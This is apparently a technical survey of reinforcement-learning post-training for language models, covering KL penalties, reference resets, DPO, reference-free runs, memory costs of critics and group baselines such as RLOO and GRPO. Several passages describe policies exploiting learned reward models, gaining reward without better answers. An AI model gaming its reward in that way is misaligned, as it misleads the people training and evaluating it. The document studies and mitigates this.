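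Extreme references were common. When they sampled pairs of answers, a Llama-2-7B reference usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a short answer is often much more likely than a long one.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers, which makes the best policy proportional to $e^{r}$ and removes the reference from the formula. This bonus would also reward gibberish if it applied to every possible text, so they apply it only to answers whose reference probability is above a threshold and keep the KL penalty for the rest. The divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the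 smaller OPT-1.3B. However, in one Llama comparison, average answer length rose from 131 to 246 tokens, and the text became slightly less fluent as measured by perplexity.

Whether the KL solution is biased depends on what the policy is for. Matching the proportions of labelers' preferences makes sense for drinks, but nobody wants a model to get a sum wrong as often as labelers prefer the wrong answer. The possible bias is more worrying for questions of value, especially because Christian and colleagues found that a reward model can inherit leanings from pretraining. The same leaning could then enter through both the reward model and the reference model.

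### Early evidence that the penalty matters

In 2022, Anthropic used a very small penalty weight of 0.001 and saw no significant effect. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and called the penalty "critical to the stability of PPO".

Zheng and colleagues started both the policy and the reference from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model. Under plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers better. The policy had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its answers grew longer, its perplexity dropped and its KL divergence from the SFT model climbed. They recommend tracking these three measures because the problem did not show up in the reward or the loss.

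They then compared ways of limiting how far the policy moved. Changing PPO's clipping range made little difference. A bonus for entropy, the unpredictability of the policy's next token, could keep training stable, but runs failed when one of its settings was changed by only 10%. The KL penalty was more dependable. With a weight of 0.05, answers improved a great deal while the divergence from the SFT model stayed close to zero. Weaker penalties gave higher reward and more drift.

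The two teams' results may be compatible, because one weight was 50 times the other and the reward scales may have differed. Both teams used a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit, so their results are weaker evidence about training with a verifier.

The penalty didn't prevent all forgetting. Scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell after PPO, though mixing pretraining text into the updates made the drop smaller. The scores probably fell because the code computes the penalty only on answers the policy writes during training, so an ability that the training prompts never require can weaken without increasing the penalty.

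### Resetting the policy

A fixed reference also limits how far training can go. Once the policy reaches $\pi^*$, reward and penalty balance, and further steps bring no improvement. Lowering $\beta$ raises the limit but lets the policy drift further from the reference. Resetting either the policy or the reference is another way to manage this trade-off.

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) periodically resets the policy during training. The code keeps a moving average of the policy's weights, $\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\theta + \eta\bar\theta$, with $\eta$ at 0.99 or 0.995. At long intervals it replaces the policy with this average, then sets the average back to the initial model. The KL reference is the initial model throughout, and the critic keeps its weights, so only the policy has to recover after a reset.

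The largest test trained LLaMA-7B for 600 epochs to answer technical questions, with resets every 260 epochs. Both methods used a KL coefficient of 0.02.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity on human answers | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| PPO | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

Ordinary PPO lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, by almost a third despite the KL penalty. The test has only 164 problems, so the drop amounts to about five of them. In a smaller experiment on writing positive film reviews, Elastic Reset without a KL penalty roughly matched the best trade-off between reward and drift that PPO reached with one. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the reset interval by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting, and they list sensitivity to that choice as a weakness.

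### Moving the reference forward

Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), a 2025 method for long runs with verifier rewards, replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent snapshot of the policy and clears the optimiser's stored averages, as *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes. Without this step, the KL term increasingly dominates the loss and the policy's updates shrink. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to later work, standard training with verifier rewards stalls in this way after a few hundred steps.

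GRPO's group averages probably make the stall worse. When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are all zero, so only the penalty acts on the policy. As the policy learns to answer more prompts correctly, a larger share of each batch only pulls it back towards its starting point.

Resets change the solution in a simple way. If every round of training reached its optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

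$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the checkpoint at the start of the first round. In the example with a reference of 0.8 and 0.2 and $\beta$ at 1, the better answer's probability would go from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.65, 0.83 and 0.93 over four rounds. The original preference fades, though no single round moves far.

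A single run with the penalty reduced to $\beta/t$ has the same optimum as a run with resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two approaches using a learned reward model. One run kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, so that its target matched that of the run with resets. This schedule did notably better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy close to the region where the reward model's scores were good in the previous round, which a weak penalty tied to a distant starting point doesn't do. Resets also did better than using a lower $\beta$ from the beginning.

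*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason, which applies even when the reward is exact. The paper measures a model's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce one of the best answers. Reinforcement learning can make coverage much worse while the average reward rises.

For example, suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.17, and a decent answer has reward 0.9 and probability 0.5. The remaining 0.33 is spread thinly over many answers with reward 0, so the average reward is 0.62. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each answer has its own adjustable score, which changes by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The score rises by $0.17 \times 0.38 \approx 0.06$ for the best answer and by $0.5 \times 0.28 = 0.14$ for the decent one. After the probabilities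 are rescaled to add up to 1, the best answer is slightly less likely than before. Its probability will recover when the decent answer dominates and the average reward approaches 0.9, but by then it may be so low that recovery is very slow.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the initial model needs at most six attempts, yet training takes exponentially many steps as the target gets closer to the maximum reward. A penalty tied to the initial model doesn't help, because it has to be weak for the policy to approach the maximum at all, and a weak penalty pulls back only after coverage has collapsed. Resets permit a strong penalty in every round. If each round comes close enough to its optimum, the shortfall in reward after $T$ rounds is at most

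$$\frac{\beta\,\log(2C)}{T},$$

where $C$ is the initial number of attempts. With $C$ at 6 and $\beta$ at 1, 25 rounds bring the policy within 0.1 of the maximum. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces a best answer at least half as often as the initial model did.

The slow case is a worst case built for the proof. The guarantees on the total number of steps also assume a policy that is linear in fixed features, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model normally changes the trunk. Still, the result is consistent with the stalls that ProRL was designed to prevent, and it suggests that a fixed reference is a poor choice for very long runs.

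### References in DPO

DPO has no reward model, but it still has a reference. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the margin $m$ starts at zero for every pair. The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when the margin reaches 2.

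In PPO, the policy learns from answers it generates itself. DPO normally uses a fixed dataset, whose answers may come from other models. The DPO loss doesn't depend on which model wrote an answer, and the source wouldn't matter if there were enough comparisons to cover every possible answer, but real datasets cover very few. A pair shows only that one answer should become more likely relative to the other, so the loss also falls if both become less likely and the rejected one's probability shrinks by a larger factor. The probability they lose can go to answers that appear in no pair. If the reference model would rarely generate either answer, the pair also provides little information about the answers the policy will actually produce.

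A common precaution is to fine-tune on the preferred answers first and use the result as both the reference and the starting policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, did this for their experiments with Pythia, a family of open models. It makes the preferred answers likely at the start but doesn't keep them so. For answers drawn from the reference itself,

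$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi),$$

which is never positive. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log probability of the kind of text the reference writes.

Gorbatovski and colleagues address this by updating the reference during training. In the soft version, the reference becomes a weighted average after every step, with weight $\alpha$ on the policy and $1-\alpha$ on the old reference. In the hard version, a copy of the policy replaces the reference every $\tau$ steps. Either method brings the margins back towards zero, which restores the size of the policy's updates. They used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 512$ for Pythia, and $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\tau = 32$ for Llama 3. At these settings, soft updates remove nearly all of the starting checkpoint's direct share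 of the reference within a few steps. With $\alpha = 0.6$, that share after ten steps is $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.01%.

The Llama 3 experiments include both matched and mismatched data. In the mismatched setting, the starting model was a base checkpoint fine-tuned on chats, and other models had written the preference pairs. In the matched setting, Llama 3 Instruct wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a separate ranking model chose the best and worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with hard updates. IPO and KTO are relatives of DPO with different loss functions.

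| Method | Others' answers, fixed reference | Others' answers, updated reference | Own answers, fixed reference | Own answers, updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.7% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 28.1% | 35.6% | 42.6% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 16.5% | 33.1% | 41.3% |

For DPO and IPO, updating the reference helped more when other models had written the data, as expected if a mismatched reference hurts training. KTO showed the opposite pattern. The two settings also start from different checkpoints, and the fixed-reference figures come from another team's paper, so the table is at most weak evidence about mismatch.

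The evidence is stronger for updating the reference in general, since all six comparisons improved. The Pythia results were more mixed. On both dialogue and summaries, the 6.9-billion-parameter DPO model with soft updates lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won. Where updating helped, it did more than loosen the penalty, because policies with an updated reference scored higher than those with a fixed one at the same large distance from the SFT model.

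### Training without a reference model

Many projects with verifier rewards set $\beta$ to zero, so they don't need to load a reference model. They usually argue that a policy can't exploit a rule-based check as it can exploit a reward model, which is the reason Yuan and colleagues gave for their long-reasoning runs. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also trained successfully without a reference model.

The penalty is also a problem for long reasoning, because it adds up over tokens and so grows as the policy learns to think for longer. If the log ratio averages 0.02 per token, it sums to 100 over a 5,000-token answer. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is then 5 points, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1. A penalty suited to chat replies would therefore suppress the long reasoning that the training is meant to produce.

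Training without a reference model still requires limiting individual updates. According to the survey, methods without regularisation rely on clipping, prompt selection and advantage normalisation. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that without a limit keeping the policy close to the version that generated the current batch, training collapsed even at very low learning rates. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities, and the mismatch grew until the run failed.

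The limit also had to use the probabilities recorded when the policy generated the answers. When the training software recomputed them, as is common in open-source code, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. Keeping this anchor takes little memory, since the code stores only one number per token and no extra network.

A run without a reference can lose variety among correct answers. Suppose the reference solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. If any correct answer earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so algebra stays three times as common as geometry however small $\beta$ is. When $\beta$ is zero, any mix of the two methods earns full reward, including algebra alone, so nothing in the objective would bring geometry back if the policy stopped using it.

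The standard penalty is an inefficient way to prevent this. In the example, moving all probability to correct answers in the original 3:1 ratio gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$. Dropping geometry as well adds only 0.29, so most of the penalty is for answering correctly.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty called CoKL that separates the two. It considers only correct answers, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 under each model, and computes

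$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\,\Vert\,\pi^{+}\big),$$

where the plus sign marks the rescaled distributions. Solving the problem every time in the old 3:1 ratio would cost nothing. Shifting to 95% algebra and 5% geometry would cost 0.23, and the cost would grow without limit as geometry disappeared. The penalty is defined only where both models sometimes succeed, so it can't preserve anything on problems the reference never solves. It also brings the reference model back into the run.

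*Scaling Up RL* keeps the ordinary penalty even with verifier rewards, on the grounds that it helps with stability and sustains entropy. Entropy is an imperfect measure of variety, because a policy can vary its wording while always using the same method. A more direct check is to count how many distinct problems the policy solves in many attempts and compare that with the starting checkpoint's count, which requires running the starting checkpoint only during evaluation. Abilities outside the training prompts are also worth testing, with or without a penalty, given what happened to C-Eval and HumanEval scores in runs that had one.

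## What do the extra models cost, and can they share weights?

Leaving out the critic frees about eight times as much memory as leaving out the reference model, because the critic is trained, and training a network takes far more memory than making predictions with a frozen one like the reference model.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts the bytes needed to train with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision, which is the usual setup. The GPU does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, while the optimiser keeps 32-bit values so that small updates aren't lost to rounding.

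| Stored for each weight | Network in training | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 bytes | – |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 bytes | – |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 bytes | – |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |

*ZeRO-Offload* (2021) and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) both count 16 bytes of memory per parameter for a network in training. At that rate, a network with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB to train. A frozen network of the same size takes 14 GB, or 2 bytes per parameter.

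| Networks in the run, 7 billion parameters each | Memory |
|---|---|
| Policy, critic, reference model and reward model | 252 GB |
| Policy and critic, with a verifier reward and no reference | 224 GB |
| Policy, reference model and reward model | 140 GB |
| Policy alone, with a verifier reward and no reference | 112 GB |

Some large projects still use a full-size critic. Yang and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent with a critic of the same architecture and size. By this count, the critic alone takes nearly 2 TB.

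The critic also adds computation. It runs a forward pass over every sampled answer to produce its predictions, then needs forward and backward passes for its update. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so if a forward pass takes 1 unit, the critic adds about 4 units per answer and the reference and reward models add 1 each. The policy's update takes about 3 units, not counting generation. Choi and colleagues estimate that a critic the size of the policy roughly doubles both memory use and the computation needed for optimisation.

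### What the count leaves out

The 16 bytes cover only the weights and what the optimiser needs to update them. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, the weights, gradients and optimiser values of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters take 24 GB, but its activations take about 60 GB for 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens. Recomputing most of the activations during the backward pass cuts this to about 8 GB but adds a third more computation. Temporary buffers take several gigabytes more, and fragmented memory can make a run fail with over 30% of the memory still free.

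The policy also has to generate text during reinforcement learning. As it does, it caches intermediate results for every earlier token, and this cache grows with the length and number of answers.

Each GPU can hold less than these totals, because software can divide the networks between GPUs (sharding). Splitting the 252 GB evenly over eight GPUs puts 31.5 GB on each, but the GPUs then exchange about 50% more data than in ordinary data-parallel training. A simpler version divides only the optimiser's values. Each network in training then takes 5.5 bytes per parameter on each of the eight GPUs, and the four networks together take 105 GB per GPU.

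Offloading moves some of the data to the computer's ordinary memory. It suits frozen networks best, since a run uses each one only briefly per batch. For networks in training, the transfers can be slow. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier systems that spent up to half their training time moving data this way.

Sharding and offloading work for any set of networks. Networks that start from the same checkpoint can save more memory by sharing weights.

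### A value head on the policy's own trunk

The critic needs the least memory when it is a value head on the policy's trunk. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the head has about 4,100 weights, and the total memory for the four networks falls from 252 to 140 GB. Ziegler and colleagues used this design in 2019, as did Hugging Face's older PPO software, although its current trainer expects a separate critic. Sharing the trunk remains common in robotics. *$\pi_\texttt{RL}$* (2025), for example, does so to save memory when training models that turn images and instructions into robot movements.

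The drawback of sharing a trunk is that the policy and value losses both change it. The value loss's gradient is proportional to the critic's error, which can be about 10 if returns reach 10 and the value head's predictions start near zero. The policy's advantages are much smaller, since developers often rescale them to a typical size of 1. The early updates may therefore mostly train the trunk to predict returns and degrade the features the policy uses to write.

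*ADAPT* (2026), which trains a multimodal language model to steer a robot through dark industrial sites, warns that this interference can occur while the critic is still adapting to the scale of the returns. It uses a stop-gradient, so the value head reads the trunk's hidden state but the value loss updates only the head. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) does the same with a much smaller recurrent network and cites earlier evidence that updating a shared encoder with the value loss destabilises training.

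A stop-gradient keeps the critic's loss from changing the policy, but the critic can then use only information already in the policy's hidden states. Choi and colleagues' method, POISE, predicts a prompt's average reward with a linear regression on those hidden states and on how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. On seven maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 25.8 before training, 50.1 after training with POISE, and 49.3 after training with PPO and a full-size critic. The hidden states therefore seem to contain most of the information needed to estimate a prompt's baseline.

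POISE gives every token in an answer the same baseline, so it doesn't replace everything a critic does. It also needs two answers per prompt, because it computes each answer's baseline from the other answer's hidden states to avoid biasing the update. When the regression used an answer's own hidden states to predict its baseline, the score fell to 40.7.

### SAPO: letting both losses train the trunk

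Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, accept the interference and try to keep it small. Their model has no value head at all. They reserve two tokens in the vocabulary, which the policy can never write, and read the value from the difference between their scores $z^+$ and $z^-$:

$$V = R_{\max}\,\frac{z^{+}-z^{-}}{\tau},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ sets the scale. The tests use tasks with many turns, in which the model writes a response, the environment reacts, and the model responds again. SAPO reads one value before each response and another after it. The first serves as the critic's prediction in GAE, which here runs over turns instead of tokens. The second never enters the advantage, but learning to predict it improves the first. Both value losses have a weight of 0.1 in the total loss.

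The table gives success rates on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) and WebShop (a simulated online shop), averaged over three seeds.

| Model and test | GRPO | PPO with separate critic | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| 7B, WebShop | 66.1% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| 14B, ALFWorld | 83.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
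| 14B, WebShop | 77.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

The results for SAPO and PPO are too close to tell apart with three seeds, so sharing the trunk did no visible harm. It lowered peak memory by 15% to 36% and the time per training step by about 23%. The largest memory saving was on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the peak fell by 49.5 GB, from 139.1 to 89.6 GB. That saving is about twice the 24 GB estimated for the critic at 16 bytes per parameter, so the critic's activations and other working memory must have contributed to it as well.

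The interference reappears when Liang and colleagues stop scaling down the value targets. Rewards in these tasks go up to 10, and SAPO normally divides the targets by 10 before computing the loss. Without this step, success on ALFWorld dropped from 94.6% to 80.5% for the smaller model and from 96.1% to 85.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Liang and colleagues suspect that large value predictions force large changes in the vocabulary scores and so disturb the policy. But targets ten times larger also make the squared error up to a hundred times larger, and the ablation doesn't show whether a smaller loss weight would have worked just as well. Under either explanation, a badly scaled reward can harm the policy directly when the trunk is shared, whereas with a separate critic it would only make the value predictions worse.

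The PPO baseline also computed one advantage per turn, which makes the comparison fair. But every token in a response received the same credit, and responses had at most 512 tokens, so the comparison didn't test whether a shared trunk can also learn reliable token-level values over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Adapters over one frozen trunk

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) avoid the conflict because they leave each shared weight matrix $W$ frozen and train only a product of two thin matrices added to it:

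$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 1 million weights, and only these need 16 bytes each. The policy and the critic can have separate adapters on the same trunk.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, turn this into a full PPO setup called Hydra-RLHF. Switching off the policy's adapters gives back the reference model. If the critic started as a copy of the reward model, switching off its adapters gives back the reward model. This reduces the stored trunks from four to two and saves about 20% of memory, with equivalent results.

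Using a single trunk requires a checkpoint that is both an SFT model and a reward model. Santacroce and colleagues train one network with a vocabulary layer and a scalar head. Its loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer plus the reward model's loss, usually with a weight of 0.1. This requires preference pairs, so they can't use ordinary SFT datasets. During PPO, one pass with all adapters off gives both the reference model's probabilities and the reward.

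They measured memory per GPU for Llama 7B on eight GPUs. "Joined" means that the policy and the critic share one set of adapters.

| Method | Trunks stored | Memory for models | Answers per GPU at once | Total memory | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 4 | 111.8 GB | 1 | 220 GB | – |
| PPO with LoRA | 4 | 53.2 GB | 1 | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
| Joined Hydra | 1 | 14.3 GB | 4 | 67.9 GB | 5.01 |
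| Hydra | 1 | 15.9 GB | 4 | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |

The figure for full PPO is scaled up from a smaller model, but it is close to the 105 GB expected from the byte count if only the optimiser's values are split across eight GPUs. Hydra's total is no lower than ordinary LoRA's because Santacroce and colleagues used the freed memory for larger batches, which account for the speed-up of about 65%.

A second set of adapters adds only 1.6 GB and made a large difference to quality. The table shows each method's expected win rate against the others, with GPT-4 as judge. The results cover four datasets for Llama and two for OPT, an older Meta model.

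| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| SFT, then PPO with LoRA | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Joint SFT and reward model | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| Joint model, then joined Hydra | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Joint model, then Hydra | 55.5% | 52.3% |

Training with shared adapters was highly unstable, and the Llama policy ended up slightly worse than before PPO. Training with separate adapters was about as stable as with ordinary LoRA. This difference is the clearest evidence of interference in these experiments, since both versions start from the same joint checkpoint.

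On OPT, Hydra did worse than ordinary LoRA, but sharing the trunk during PPO may not be the cause. Before PPO, the joint checkpoint was 5.6 points behind the SFT checkpoint, and PPO improved it by 8.8 points, compared with 7.5 for ordinary LoRA. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a model this small lacks the capacity to learn both tasks at once. Hydra's lead on Llama is also hard to attribute to sharing, because its joint checkpoint was a better reward model.

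Software support for sharing weights is uneven. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, a guide to adapters in TRL, describes PPO with one base model that supplies the policy, the reference and, through a separate adapter, the reward. It notes that nobody has tested convergence extensively. Its sample code puts the value head on the policy's adapted trunk, so the critic shares the policy's adapters, as in joined Hydra. In TRL's current PPO trainer, the adapter option applies only to the policy. Recovering the reference by disabling the adapters is better established. PyTorch's torchtune library includes a function, *disable_adapter*, partly to do this in DPO.

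Freezing part of a separate critic is a compromise between adapters and full training. In a dense 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the attention layers hold about a third of the weights. Freezing them, as SAO does, would save 14 bytes per frozen weight, or about 30 GB. The saving is much smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, where most of the weights are outside attention. The critic's trainable layers are separate from the policy, so the critic's loss can't update the policy's weights.

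### Smaller critics

A critic can also be smaller than the policy. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained policies of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with "mini-critics", most of them between 0.6 and 4 billion. All started from Qwen3 base checkpoints.

A single mini-critic with 0.6 billion parameters and no warm-up could improve an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less than a full-size critic did. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could also guide the 8-billion-parameter policy but failed with the 14-billion-parameter one, which needed a 4-billion-parameter critic.

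Averaging two critics should reduce their errors, but only if the errors differ. If each critic's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Averaging two critics' predictions halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if the errors are identical. Liu and colleagues found that two critics trained on the same data from the same checkpoint made almost identical predictions, even though their heads were initialized differently. Eisenstein and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with reward models that shared the same pretraining.

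Liu and colleagues divide the answers to each prompt equally between the critics, so each critic sees every problem but learns from different attempts at it. A random split of the whole dataset could leave the critics with different experience of the same prompt, and Liu and colleagues warn that the resulting disagreements can make the policy collapse. With the equal split, the critics' predictions differed more and the policy improved. Using more than two critics brought no comparable gain.

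The method also skips the policy update at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the theory that there is little left to learn there. It excludes the 20% where they disagree most from the entropy bonus, so that the policy doesn't explore at tokens that have little to do with the reasoning.

With a 14-billion-parameter policy, two 4-billion-parameter critics gave the best results on all four maths benchmarks and beat GRPO by about 3 points on average. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics also worked, although a single one had failed. The full method beat ordinary PPO by more than 6 points with the 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 with the two larger policies. The PPO baseline lacked the two rules based on disagreement, which were worth about 6 and 7 points in separate tests, so these margins don't show that small critics predict better than large ones. Liu and colleagues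 found that larger critics gave better policies when only the size of the two critics varied, and they recommend using the largest that fit in memory.

By the byte count, two critics of 1.7 billion parameters take 54 GB, compared with 224 GB for one of 14 billion. Peak memory fell by about 20%, and each step took about 20 seconds less. But the method needs several answers per prompt to divide between the critics, and it worked best with 32, so it doesn't offer the saving that SAO gets from sampling only one. All the tests used Qwen3 models and answers of at most 8,192 tokens, and Liu and colleagues leave testing a wider range of random seeds to future work.

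A critic of a different size can't be a copy of the policy, so it loses the benefit of starting from the same checkpoint. It has to come from a smaller pretrained model, which is weaker at mathematics and may have trouble following the larger model's reasoning. If the policy has had supervised fine-tuning, the critic lacks that training unless the developer fine-tunes it separately. The critic also needs the policy's tokenizer to make a prediction at every token, which in practice favours a model from the same family. It can't share a trunk or adapters with the policy, so all of its memory use is additional.

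Small critics may still work because a critic learns much of what it needs from the policy's successes and failures, as Shan and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5 suggested. InstructGPT's small critics also had the advantage of starting from a trained reward model. When the reward comes from a verifier, a small critic usually has to start from a plain language-model checkpoint.

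## Why do many methods drop the critic?

Shrinking the critic saves memory, but many projects leave it out altogether. PPO gets its baseline from the critic, but a baseline can also come from the rewards of other sampled answers.

### Baselines from sampled rewards

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, changes the log probability of an answer in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. In 2019, Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed sampling $k$ answers to a prompt and using the average reward of the others as each answer's baseline. This is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to RLHF:

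$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In the same notation, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. RLOO subtracts from each reward the average of the other three, which is 1/3 for a correct answer and 2/3 for a wrong one, so the advantages are 2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and 2/3. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four, 1/2, and divides by the standard deviation, also 1/2, which gives 1, −1, −1 and 1. Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its general-purpose models V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

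Two other methods don't need a group of answers for each prompt. ReMax generates a second answer by always choosing the policy's most likely token and uses that answer's reward as the baseline, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean advantage of the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so one answer per prompt is enough.

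Hu and colleagues object to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If a reward model scores four answers 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.01, GRPO gives them the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so trivial differences count as much as important ones. A standardised score in a group of $k$ can't exceed $\sqrt{k-1}$, or about 2.6 for eight answers, so they overstate the problem when they write that advantages explode if the scores nearly agree. For groups of answers, they recommend subtracting the group mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the batch. They cite a large comparison, ScaleRL, that found batch-level scaling only "slightly superior", so the choice probably matters less than having a sensible baseline.

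### Does a pretrained policy need a critic?

A critic provides a baseline that reduces noise in the policy update, so it is worthwhile only if there is enough noise to remove. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF has too little noise to justify one. The high variance that motivated PPO's critic arose in training from random or weak starting points. An SFT checkpoint already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, which should make large, erratic updates much rarer.

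In a Llama SFT model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, probability was concentrated on a few tokens at each step after the first token of an answer. The most likely token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had more than 90%.

A rough calculation suggests how much this helps. The gradient of a sampled token's log probability with respect to the vocabulary scores has an expected squared length of

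$$1-\sum_v p_v^2,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. This is almost 1 if all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, and at most 0.64 if the top token averages 60%. Concentration alone thus removes at least a third of this source of noise, which is useful but hardly decisive.

The training results are stronger evidence. Ahmadian and colleagues ran PPO on chat prompts with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward increased as $\lambda$ approached 1. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did not hurt performance. They then compared methods by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

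| Method | Baseline | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient, $\lambda=1$, no clipping | Critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of past rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers | Average of the other answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The middle two rows are the most informative about the critic. Replacing its predictions with a simple moving average never lowered the win rate. RLOO's larger lead is harder to interpret because RLOO also sampled several answers to each prompt.

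A biased critic could also explain the effect of $\lambda$, because it would produce the same pattern even if the updates were noisy. The Llama policy trained with PPO also ended up writing only 16.5 tokens per answer on average. Yuan and colleagues traced similar shortening to a badly initialised critic, although nobody has tested whether the cause was the same here.

The main objection is that the answers in these experiments were short, averaging 16 to 61 tokens across the reinforcement learning methods in the Llama dialogue runs. If every token has an advantage of about the same size, the variance of the summed gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The gradient from a 5,000-token answer then has about 100 times the variance of the gradient from a 50-token answer. If the same few choices decide whether each answer succeeds, the useful part of the update is no larger.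 Dividing by length, as GRPO does, shrinks the useful part along with the noise.

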